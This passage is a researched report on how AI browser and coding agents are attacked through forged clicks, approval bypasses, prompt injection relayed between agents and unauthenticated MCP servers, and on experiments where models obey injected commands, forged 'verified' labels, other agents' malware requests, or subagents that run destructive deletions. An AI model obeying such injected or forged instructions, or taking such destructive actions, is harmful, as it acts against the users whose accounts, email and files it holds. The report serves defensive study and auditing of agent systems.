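LayerX reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome to Anthropic on 27 April 2026. Other browser extensions can run scripts as part of the claude.ai page, and Claude for Chrome could not distinguish those scripts from Anthropic's. LayerX built an extension that used this flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and take source code from a private repository. LayerX said even an extension with no permissions could use the flaw. Its test extension declared no permissions, but it did have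 to run a script on claude.ai. LayerX sent its commands through a message type called `onboarding_task`, which Koi had also used, according to VPNCentral.

Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the issue, and that an upcoming release would remove the part of the extension that handled these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added approval steps for sensitive actions. LayerX found that its attack still worked if the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude doesn't stop for approval. It also found a way to open a separate session that didn't require approvals, even if the user had chosen to be asked. Later changes in May limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

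LayerX has a commercial interest because it sells browser security and Akamai has announced that it is acquiring the company. But Anthropic acknowledged the issue, so the basic finding doesn't depend on LayerX's account alone.

### Claude for Chrome: trusting the click

The nine tasks start when someone clicks a particular button on claude.ai. Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a person had made the click, so a script from another extension could start any of the tasks. Browsers record whether a person made a click in a property called `isTrusted`, which is true for a real click and false for one that a script generates.

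The Hacker News reported in July that three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* mentions another that modifies sales leads in Salesforce, and one that finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user must approve before Claude does anything, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on, which lets the task run immediately.

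This flaw was less serious than the one LayerX reported because an attacker could no longer write the prompt. Starting the Gmail task doesn't by itself give the attacker the emails, since Claude works in a side panel that the web page cannot read. The attacker would need to benefit from one of the nine tasks as Anthropic wrote it, or combine this flaw with another.

LayerX had already found a similar problem with approvals. The extension did not tie an approval to a particular action, so a script could supply a general "yes" and the extension would treat it as the user's decision, as it did with the click.

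Manifold also reported that the side panel would skip all permission checks if its own address contained a certain parameter. Only the extension can build that address, so an outsider cannot use it directly. Anthropic closed the report as informative, on the grounds that the extension sets the parameter only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold was concerned that a future bug might let someone else set it. LayerX reported that another extension could open a session without approvals in version 1.0.70, which gives that concern a practical basis, although The Hacker News found no direct remote route in version 1.0.80.

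Manifold sent both reports on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. It later closed the report about clicks because it was tracking the underlying problem under LayerX's finding, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Before 9 June, it marked the internal report for that fix as resolved. On 7 July, Manifold compared version 1.0.80 with the version it had first tested and found the relevant code identical. The Hacker News unpacked the new version and confirmed that both faults remained.

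As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or publicly responded to Manifold's findings. Later releases may include a patch. A developer can test for the click fault by checking whether the installed version rejects a script-generated click. Users can reduce the risk by turning off "Act without asking" and removing extensions they don't trust.

### Why the fixes left the same kind of fault

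Anthropic's changes were real restrictions, but the extension went on accepting indirect signs of who was asking.

| Change to Claude for Chrome | New restriction | What could still pass for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0.41 | Prompts from one address only | Another extension's script on that page |
| Version 1.0.70, May 2026 | Approval for sensitive actions | The same script, if Claude was running without approvals |
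| Fixed task list, May 2026 | Nine tasks in place of free prompts | A click generated by a script |

Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that the task list changed "what could be asked, but not who could ask it". The same is true of the approval step. The change after Koi's report restricted who could ask, but only by page address. A script that another extension runs as part of claude.ai has the correct address, so it passes this check however short the list of allowed addresses is.

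Checking `isTrusted` would take about one line of code and would stop the forged clicks that Manifold demonstrated. But the check wouldn't prove what the user intended, because a script that controls a page can change what a button appears to do, and the browser will still correctly mark the click as a person's. LayerX used a version of this against Claude, relabelling a sharing button so that the model did not recognise it.

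LayerX recommends signed requests, a list of trusted extensions in place of trusted websites, and single-use approvals that each cover one action. Signed requests need care because a rogue script may be able to read a signing key kept in the page. Single-use approvals look more promising if the user gives them in the side panel, which other extensions' scripts cannot reach. The default mode already works partly like this. However, it is less convenient, since people turn on "Act without asking" to avoid repeated questions, and starting a task from the website is easier than retyping it in the panel.

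Anthropic had some reason to treat the later reports as less urgent. The attacker must first persuade someone to install a malicious extension that can run on claude.ai, and such an extension could already read the user's conversations there. In the default mode, a person can also stop a forged request before it takes effect. But Claude for Chrome can access the user's Gmail, which an extension limited to claude.ai cannot do directly. LayerX called the result a confused deputy, and it fits Hardy's description of one well.

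### Trusting an agent because it belongs to the project

An account can identify who sent a message without showing who originated the request in it. Google's public repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, had a flaw of this kind in 2026. Anyone could submit a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and an agent called adk-bot read, labelled and commented on each one. A more powerful group of agents was supposed to respond only to people with a recognized role in the project, such as members and collaborators.

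However, Google had given adk-bot a collaborator's account. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *I'll Just Call You* that a stranger could use a pull request to get adk-bot to post a comment that called one of the restricted agents. That agent's gate let the request through because it came from a collaborator's account, without checking whether adk-bot was repeating a stranger's words. Prompt injection was necessary to make adk-bot write the comment, but the missing check on origin let a stranger use adk-bot, an agent that could label proposals, to command agents reserved for maintainers.

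Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, reported this to Google on 2 June. The restricted agents held a token that would have let an attacker edit maintainers' comments, dismiss reviews and post an approving review as the project's automation account. The attacker could have used these permissions to fake a convincing record that someone had requested a review of malicious code and that the code had passed. A maintainer would still have had to merge the code.

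Within days, Google added another pair of agents with the same gate. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote code to fix the problems when a collaborator asked. The analysing agent also posted as adk-bot, so it could make that request. The fixing agent's controls were weak enough that an attacker could have run commands on its machine and taken adk-bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin reported this on 5 June. He could not determine whether the token allowed changes to the project's main code.

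Google credited the first report and hardened the repository, but it paid no reward because the attack relied on deceiving a maintainer. It had removed the second pair of agents by 2 July and confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google considered the danger smaller than it looked because code went through another internal review before reaching the product. It also confirmed that the exposed key gave access to Vertex AI, its cloud service for AI models, within a project used for managing GitHub.

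Pillar Security called this the first practical case of using one agent to exploit another in a real production system. The faulty configuration was in production, and other researchers had already made adk-bot print text of their choosing there. But Lisichkin tested the step from one agent to the other in a copy of the setup. *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation*, by another security vendor, PointGuard AI, records no confirmed attack.

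The simplest fix is to give a public-facing agent its own account with few privileges, as Lisichkin recommends. The gate would then have blocked adk-bot's comments. PointGuard AI goes further, recommending that agents pass on the provenance of outside content and that each handover be authorised anew. This would also cover agents with legitimate reasons to call one another, where simply blocking the calls would stop useful work.

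### Mohiuddin's reports on trust between agents

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, argues that this problem is built into the way developers combine agent protocols. His preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) describes attacks that enter through one protocol and reach abilities available only through another. In one scenario, an agent that has read hostile text through MCP gives a task to a second agent through A2A, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate because it comes from a peer agent. In another, a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one.

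The reasoning is sound, and it matches what happened with adk-bot, although that case involved GitHub comments rather than A2A. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, has also demonstrated a malicious agent manipulating another over a long exchange, and stressed that the fault was not in A2A itself. Evidence that Mohiuddin's full chain works against deployed systems is weaker. In June he submitted *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The document is a draft, not a standard, and expires on 3 December 2026. It says that a downstream agent "inherits the originating agent's trust", but lists the problem as an area for further analysis. Mohiuddin had tried his scanning tool only on test servers built to contain the flaws, and the tool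 looked for faults in single servers.

In October, Mohiuddin published an update that attracted wider attention. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* ("AI agents have learned to infect each other with commands through MCP trust relationships"; Antipov, 2026) covered it. The confirmed faults are less dramatic than that headline. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that fixed flaws Mohiuddin reported: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five had server-side request forgery flaws, in which a server fetches a caller-supplied address without checking where it leads. A caller could use such a server to reach internal systems closed to the public.

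Google's acknowledgement is the best documented. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of MCP Toolbox, the same product that had lacked host checks. Google rated its severity 8.0, credited Mohiuddin and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The details of the other four fixes come from Mohiuddin's own account. He also said that five MCP servers run by US federal bodies, including one for veterans' claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

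Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would make this mistake independently, and the fixes support his prediction. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so the fault was new in JPMorgan's version. Estimating how common the fault is would also require knowing how many of the servers he tested did not have it.

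The flaws behind the five fixes share an assumption with the earlier cases, that whatever reaches a server through an agent must be legitimate, though none of them shows one agent obeying another. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) notes that the dangerous address could come from an attacker or from a "malicious data-driven prompt", and Google's server treated both as it would treat a developer's request. Google added lists of permitted and forbidden network addresses, so the server can refuse a forbidden destination without knowing who asked for it. This works because some destinations are wrong for every caller. But whether a payment to a supplier is right depends on who approved it, so the accounts assistant could not rely on such a list alone.

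## How often deployed agents lack identity checks and usable records

Estimating how common unchecked requests are requires counting both the systems that check callers and those that don't. In 2026 two teams did this for MCP servers on the public internet, and other groups surveyed companies about the accounts their agents use. Neither source gives a rate for all deployed agents, because the scans cover only what a stranger can reach from outside and the surveys rely on what staff believe about their own systems.

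### MCP servers that accept anyone

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues published the larger scan, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, in May 2026. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidate addresses, then sent each one the message that opens an MCP session. Of the 7,973 that replied correctly, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% required a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard under which a user logs in and grants a program limited access to an account.

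A scan can't show whether a developer forgot to require authentication or meant the server to be public. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold anything sensitive. One was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, from which any visitor could have retrieved more than 5,000 records.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a higher figure. In four runs during July, Padilla confirmed 640 public servers and tested the behaviour of 414, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of those may still have checked callers, because a server that requires a fixed key also lacks OAuth. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' scan is 69.55%. The remaining difference may come from where each study looked for servers, or from the testing itself, since a server that rejects unknown callers is harder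 to test.

Many public servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in the third run, 41.6% were gone by the fourth, three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but developers shutting down test servers would produce the same result.

A login may also be flawed. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, most often in how the server lets new client programs register themselves. These 119 aren't typical, because the team left out hundreds of servers it couldn't test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. It also dropped 32 that advertised OAuth but required no authentication, so counting advertised logins slightly overstates how many servers require one.

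*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers more servers by examining their code without contacting them. Its August snapshot includes 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of those in a public registry. A code scan can find risky patterns in servers that nobody has put online, and it cannot show whether an operator has added a login in front of a server. The median server had one star, a user's bookmark on a code-hosting site, so many of these servers may have few users.

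The live scans miss servers on private networks, where a company would normally put a payment tool, and servers that only communicate with a program on the same computer. They also miss controls outside the protocol, such as an approval step in the application or a limit set by the bank.

### Agents acting under someone else's name

Most of the evidence on agents inside companies comes from surveys. In one, 68% of organisations said they could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's actions from a person's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that they could not do so "very clearly", so some may be able to most of the time. Aembit, which sells access management for software, commissioned the survey.

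Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations use a shared or generic service account for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 52% use an identity that belongs to an application or workload. Only 36% give the agent its own identity, and 12% are unsure. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several arrangements, so the 36% may include organisations where only some agents have their own identity.

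If the accounts assistant pays through the finance director's account, the bank's log will name the director, even if a supplier's email prompted the payment. With a shared service account, the log shows that some program paid but not which one. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that agents running with a user's authority undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something in a way they cannot later deny. Fixed keys have a similar weakness because anyone who obtains one can use it. The 29% of servers that rely on them can refuse requests without a valid key, but they cannot identify who is using the key.

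In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of surveyed organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. Organisations that doubted they would pass might still do so.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects and concluded that agent systems widely lack the basic security that reliable records depend on. Six projects are a small sample, and the count does not directly measure whether the projects' logs separate an agent's actions from its user's.

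### How much hostile text agents are likely to meet

Missing checks matter more if agents often read text written to misuse them. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages a day would meet one roughly every four months.

Most of those injections would have purposes other than theft. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to detect bots. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets, although 157 contained commands, including destructive ones such as deleting a database table.

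But agents don't read pages at random. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, though job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites. The search covered few pages behind a login and no email, where the accounts assistant would read a supplier's text. A hostile site can also show an injection only to AI agents, so that the crawler collecting pages for such studies misses it. The numbers may also be rising. Google repeated its own scan and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though most were still unsophisticated.

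Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with the pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML (the page's code) and 0.2% with the server's raw response. The difference was partly because the longer formats overwhelmed some models, which gave no usable answer. But most injections were in parts of the page that visitors can't see, and converting the page to plain text removes the code that shows they were hidden. The models had no tools to misuse, so the percentages don't measure how often an agent would take a harmful action.

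### What the record of one payment should contain

Suppose the accounts assistant paid £480 for invoice 118 to the account ending 41, and the supplier says the money never arrived. An investigator would need a record with at least the seven fields below. The last column gives a question the investigator could not answer if only that field were missing.

| Field | Entry for this payment | Question left unanswered without it |
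|---|---|---|
| Principal | The accounts clerk who started the task | Whose authority was the assistant using? |
| Agent | The accounts assistant, with its version and run number | Did this assistant make the payment, or did the clerk or another program? |
| Tool | The payment tool | Did the assistant send money or only prepare a payment? |
| Arguments | £480, account ending 41, invoice 118 | Does the payment match the invoice? |
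| Sources | The clerk's request and a note of unknown origin | Where did the account number come from? |
| Approval | The finance director, for this amount and account | Did anyone with authority agree to this payment? |
| Time | Approval at 10:02, payment at 10:05 | Did the approval come first? |

Recording more events doesn't make up for a missing field. Nian and colleagues prove this for any rule that software can check against a log, such as "every payment needs prior approval". If a field needed to check the rule is missing from the record of every relevant step, the log cannot show whether the agent complied with the rule or broke it. For example, if the software never records approvals, adding more payment records won't show whether anyone approved a particular payment.

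A blank approval field is ambiguous too, because it could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem for whole phases of a run, and suggest that software may need to mark where each phase starts and ends. So the assistant should record the note's origin as "unknown" rather than leave it blank, and should also record the default trust it applied. An investigator could then see that the payment relied on a default and look for other payments that did.

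The log should also include refused attempts. If the assistant tried to pay £960, was stopped by a £500 limit and then paid £480 twice, each payment would look proper on its own.

The sources field is the hardest to fill in. Wang and colleagues distinguish a process view, which covers how a run unfolded, from a support view, which links claims and actions to the evidence for or against them. Different runs can produce the same support view, so a list of evidence for the payment cannot show how the assistant came to make the payment. The support view marks a link as a candidate if content from a source flowed into a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim. The link between the unsigned note and the claim that invoice 118 was approved would be a candidate.

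Software can list everything a model read before it called a payment tool, but the list could include hundreds of messages. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method, tested on simulated runs, for picking out the messages relevant to an auditor's question. The results can guide an investigator, but they don't prove what caused the model's choice.

The record also needs protection from later changes. Nian and colleagues rank the options in four levels:

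- No protection.
- A log that only accepts additions.
- A log in which each entry is linked to the previous one by a cryptographic fingerprint, so that altering an entry breaks the chain.
- Digital signatures, which outsiders can verify for themselves.

In tests, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for someone waiting for a payment to notice. But these methods can't correct an entry that was false from the start. For example, if the software records an approval because a note contained the word "approved", signing the record preserves the mistake.

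### Official work on identity and logging

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's plans for a project on agents used by companies. The project would cover how to distinguish agents from people, link them to the users they act for and log what they do. It would also track where prompts and input data come from, to help decide what an agent may do. The paper poses but does not answer the questions of how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. The project's first stage excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, such as one that a supplier might send to negotiate with the accounts assistant.

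The February paper from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments, and the centre is inviting more. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the page's term for what the paper called AI.) The centre has not yet published a project description.

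NIST already advises giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. Companies can do much of this with existing standards such as OAuth. It is harder with consumers, who may give an agent their password. NIST also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. The approval field would then record a click even if the person had not considered the payment.

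Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance in May, titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named accountability gaps among the risks of agents when it announced the guidance. TechInformed reports that the agencies tell operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes of identity and privilege. Doing so would capture most of the information needed for the seven fields, but someone would still have to work out that the account number came from the note.

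### What detailed records cost

Monitoring this much reduces privacy. The accounts assistant's log would gather suppliers' bank details and staff emails in one searchable place, which a thief could also use. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, so a record kept for security can give an attacker access.

Removing personal details from logs afterwards isn't always practical. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing harmful agents to their operators, comes with published research data but omits every conversation log from one dataset, because a few contained personal information that could not be anonymised without distorting the data. Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy as an open problem in the field.

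Storing references instead of contents can reduce the risk. The payment record could hold the supplier email's identifier, its origin and a cryptographic fingerprint, while the email stays in the mailbox under the usual access rules. If the company later deleted the email, an investigator would still know that outside text had contributed to the payment, but not what the text was. Fingerprints don't protect short values such as account numbers, because someone could try every possible number until one matched.

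*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to trace an agent to the account behind it without making the agent reveal its operator to everyone it deals with. The system uses canaries, distinctive markers that connect an agent's behaviour to the logs of the company hosting its model. If the agent causes harm, an authorised party can work with that company to find the account.

Storage costs depend mainly on how much text the log duplicates. A log of every full prompt saves the same email repeatedly, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If each payment took 20 model calls of 400 kilobytes, forty payments a day would produce about 117 gigabytes of logs a year. One seven-field record of 2 kilobytes per payment would produce about 29 megabytes. The company could keep these short records for as long as anyone might dispute a payment, save each full message only once, and delete the messages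 sooner.

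## Experiments on how models judge who is speaking

If software doesn't check where a request came from, the model's judgement is the last safeguard before the agent acts. Researchers can test that judgement by keeping a request or claim the same and changing only its apparent source. This can show that the source changed the model's response, which an incident report rarely can. But the tasks are artificial, so their error rates don't reliably predict those of deployed agents. Few experiments include text with no stated source.

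### Text with no stated source

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) includes a direct test of this case. The test used questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, and kept only those that a model could answer correctly on its own. The model then saw each question with a wrong draft answer. The line above the draft credited a teammate or "an unverified tool", or gave no source and just read "Candidate analysis:". The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

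| Model | Questions | No draft | Teammate | Unverified tool | No stated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 1.6% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

A draft with no stated source misled the models about as often as a teammate's, and labeling a draft "unverified" barely helped. Kimi K2.6's figures differ by only three questions, so the gap could be chance. Telling the models that the evidence took precedence over a teammate's draft also made little difference. These results don't suggest that models become stricter when the source is missing, though a model might be more careful with a payment than with a quiz question.

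*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on 450 tasks in which the model had to choose its next tool call and the call's arguments. Each prompt contained enough reliable information to make the right choice. The researchers then added a statement pointing to a different choice and marked it as either trusted or untrusted.

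With a written policy explaining which sources could decide the matter, the models chose wrongly 6.7% of the time before the statement was added, 9.5% when it was labeled untrusted and 12.2% when it was labeled trusted. Without the policy, the error rates were 14.9% with the untrusted label and 15.9% with the trusted one, so the label alone made little difference. The policy helped some models much more than others. With the untrusted statement, it cut Mistral's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but barely changed DeepSeek's. An application that labels a note as untrusted should therefore also explain what untrusted notes may be used for.

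Unauthorised text can influence a model more when better information is missing. In one of Liao and colleagues' tasks, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old saved preference was for four. A small Qwen model correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, the model chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it went back to two. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of their comparisons. Their main experiment had no unlabelled version of the added statement, so it can't show whether models would have treated an unlabelled statement as trusted or untrusted.

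### Labels that claim authority

A label can also make a false claim more persuasive. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that gave a wrong answer "according to the verified source". In seven models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. Most models deferred more to the supposed source than to a user who claimed to be an expert. The researchers also varied the wording for the five open-weight models and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect.

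In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a similar pattern across 11 models and four datasets covering mathematical, legal and medical reasoning. The models accepted wrong answers more often, and became more confident, when the person endorsing the answer had more expertise.

The word "verified" is as easy to forge in a note as "approved by the finance director". The neutral condition in Kumar and Chopra's experiment had no note, so it doesn't show how the same wrong answer would have affected the models if it had come without a source.

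An agent may give its notes extra weight simply because it kept them. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave three models suggestions about moral dilemmas. All three gave a suggestion more weight when it was presented as a memory than when it was presented plainly. They also gave more weight to suggestions from the user than to those from another AI. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the most weight to suggestions attributed to themselves, which had about three times the effect of suggestions attributed to the user. If models make payment decisions the same way, a supplier's sentence could become more persuasive once the assistant has saved it.

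Models also differ in how they handle claims of permission. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible tasks, along with forged authorisation or information about what other agents had done. Anthropic's Fable did not take the other agents' example as permission, and OpenAI's Sol largely ignored it. But Sol treated the forged authorisation as a serious competing claim to authority.

### Requests from another agent

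In the best-known study of trust between agents, *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware by three routes: a direct prompt, hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved, and a request from another agent that had read such a document. Direct prompts worked on 17 models, documents on 15 and requests from another agent on all 18.

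Only a few models responded differently depending on the route. One model, Llama 4, resisted the direct prompt but obeyed the other agent. Two more, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, resisted the document but obeyed the agent. The researchers also counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 trials succeeded, so the results don't distinguish a model that failed once from one that failed every time.

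The experiment also changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, and it received the command without the persuasive text that the attackers had used elsewhere. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other AI agents more than people, but an agent set up to obey might run the command no matter who sent it. They didn't test the same command from an unnamed sender. In the HotpotQA test, where only the label changed, a teammate's draft was no more persuasive than an unlabelled one. That test used different models and involved no commands, so it isn't conclusive, but it makes the agent's instructions a plausible explanation.

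The accounts assistant faces the same practical danger either way. If a payment subagent pays whatever the main agent asks it to, the supplier's email has to be checked before the request reaches the subagent, or in the payment tool itself. Relying on a model to recognise the danger isn't enough, because in the direct test five of the models identified the request as malicious and ran it anyway.

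An attacker can also alter a message without changing the sender's name. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agent-in-the-middle" attack, in which the attacker intercepts messages on their way to one agent and changes their contents, without taking over any agent. The altered messages still appear to come from an agent that the receiver normally works with. A model has little chance of spotting a well-written change, but software can detect it if the sender signs each message.

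### How a subagent's name affects its authority

When an agent hands out work, it may judge its subagents by their names before seeing what they can do. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with a benchmark called TrustFork. An agent called the orchestrator divides each task among four subagents and decides whose advice to follow. Three work for the user, while the fourth ignores a danger, follows an attacker's plan or tries to gain authority. The orchestrator can't change any files itself, so harm can happen only if it gives a subagent that power.

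TrustFork has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, including malicious add-ons and poisoned memories. Mao and colleagues ran eight models as orchestrators in up to three harnesses, the software that runs an agent and passes messages to it. The 16 combinations of model and harness produced 27,826 valid runs. Depending on the task, the orchestrator saw each subagent's model name, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, or no label at all. Some of the labels were false.

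In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with a cache cleaner that would in fact delete every cache directory. A subagent from another company's model family got the job under a false label that placed it in the orchestrator's own family, and it ran the cleaner. The subagent that really belonged to the orchestrator's family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

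The table shows what happened to the risky subagent across the eight orchestrators in one harness, OpenCode.

| Outcome for the risky subagent | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained its risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| It received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what was done | 18.1% | 25.3% |

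Reversing the labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, but it had a much smaller effect, about seven percentage points, on what the agents finally did. Even that effect may not be due entirely to the labels, because TrustFork assigns a set of models to each labelling condition, and in the paired examples that Mao and colleagues give, the models change along with the label.

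Orchestrators were also slow to withdraw authority. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it 72.0% of the time, averaged over the 16 combinations. When the orchestrator could choose which subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence, and 48.8% produced none even when it consulted all four. When all four had answered, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed its mind before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it changed its mind afterwards.

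The researchers tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, though the final harm score got slightly worse in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. The orchestrator may have taken the proof as a reason to trust the advice. Forcing a check before action helped on most measures in two harnesses, but it increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

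In TrustFork's hidden-label condition, the orchestrator doesn't know which model is behind each subagent, but it does know that the response came from one of its own four subagents. The condition therefore doesn't test unknown origin, as in the case of the unsigned note about invoice 118, which may not have come from one of the agent's own subagents.

### What happens inside the model

Ye and colleagues attribute the success of false labels and familiar wording to what they call role confusion. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers placed identical web text inside different role markers, such as those for a user or a tool, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the activations. Because the text was the same for every marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect.

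They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. Even inside the model, the style of the text had more effect than the marker. In four open-weight models, the probe still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

In another test, which used a conversation about gardening, Ye and colleagues measured how strongly one model registered its own reasoning as reasoning. The figure was 85% with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. That is one conversation and one model, but it suggests that a model infers the source of unmarked text from its style rather than registering the source as unknown.

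The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. The researchers hid a command to send a secret file to an outsider in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They introduced the command in 212 ways, some of which declared that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model registered the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when the model registered it as most like user text.

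Attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning give stronger evidence that style causes models to misjudge who is speaking. In a test with harmful questions, fake reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the same arguments in a different style, success fell to 10%. The probes cover only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

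*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that probes identified source labels in four open-weight models with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. This probably doesn't contradict the previous finding, because further tests on two models, including a test that described the same source in different words, indicated that the probes were detecting the wording and not a general idea of origin. The experiments also did not establish that the information the probes detected affects which tools a model calls.

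Deference to a source and deference to a user also seem to be partly separate inside a model. Kumar and Chopra found a pattern of activations linked to each and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6. Two other model families gave similar results. A developer who trains a model not to flatter its users therefore still needs to test whether it accepts any claim marked "verified".

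Position also affects which instruction a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) moved the same instructions between the operator, the user, a tool result and a saved note, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, counting only replies that followed one or the other. That fell to 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages.

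The operator's instruction is supposed to outrank the others. When it came first and conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen 3 models followed it only 6% to 17% of the time. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by role, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction. Laddha and colleagues gave every instruction a role and put the plain, unlabelled ones in the user's role, so they did not test instructions with a missing source. But their results imply that moving the unsigned note within the prompt could change whether the assistant obeys it.

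### How much training has improved resistance

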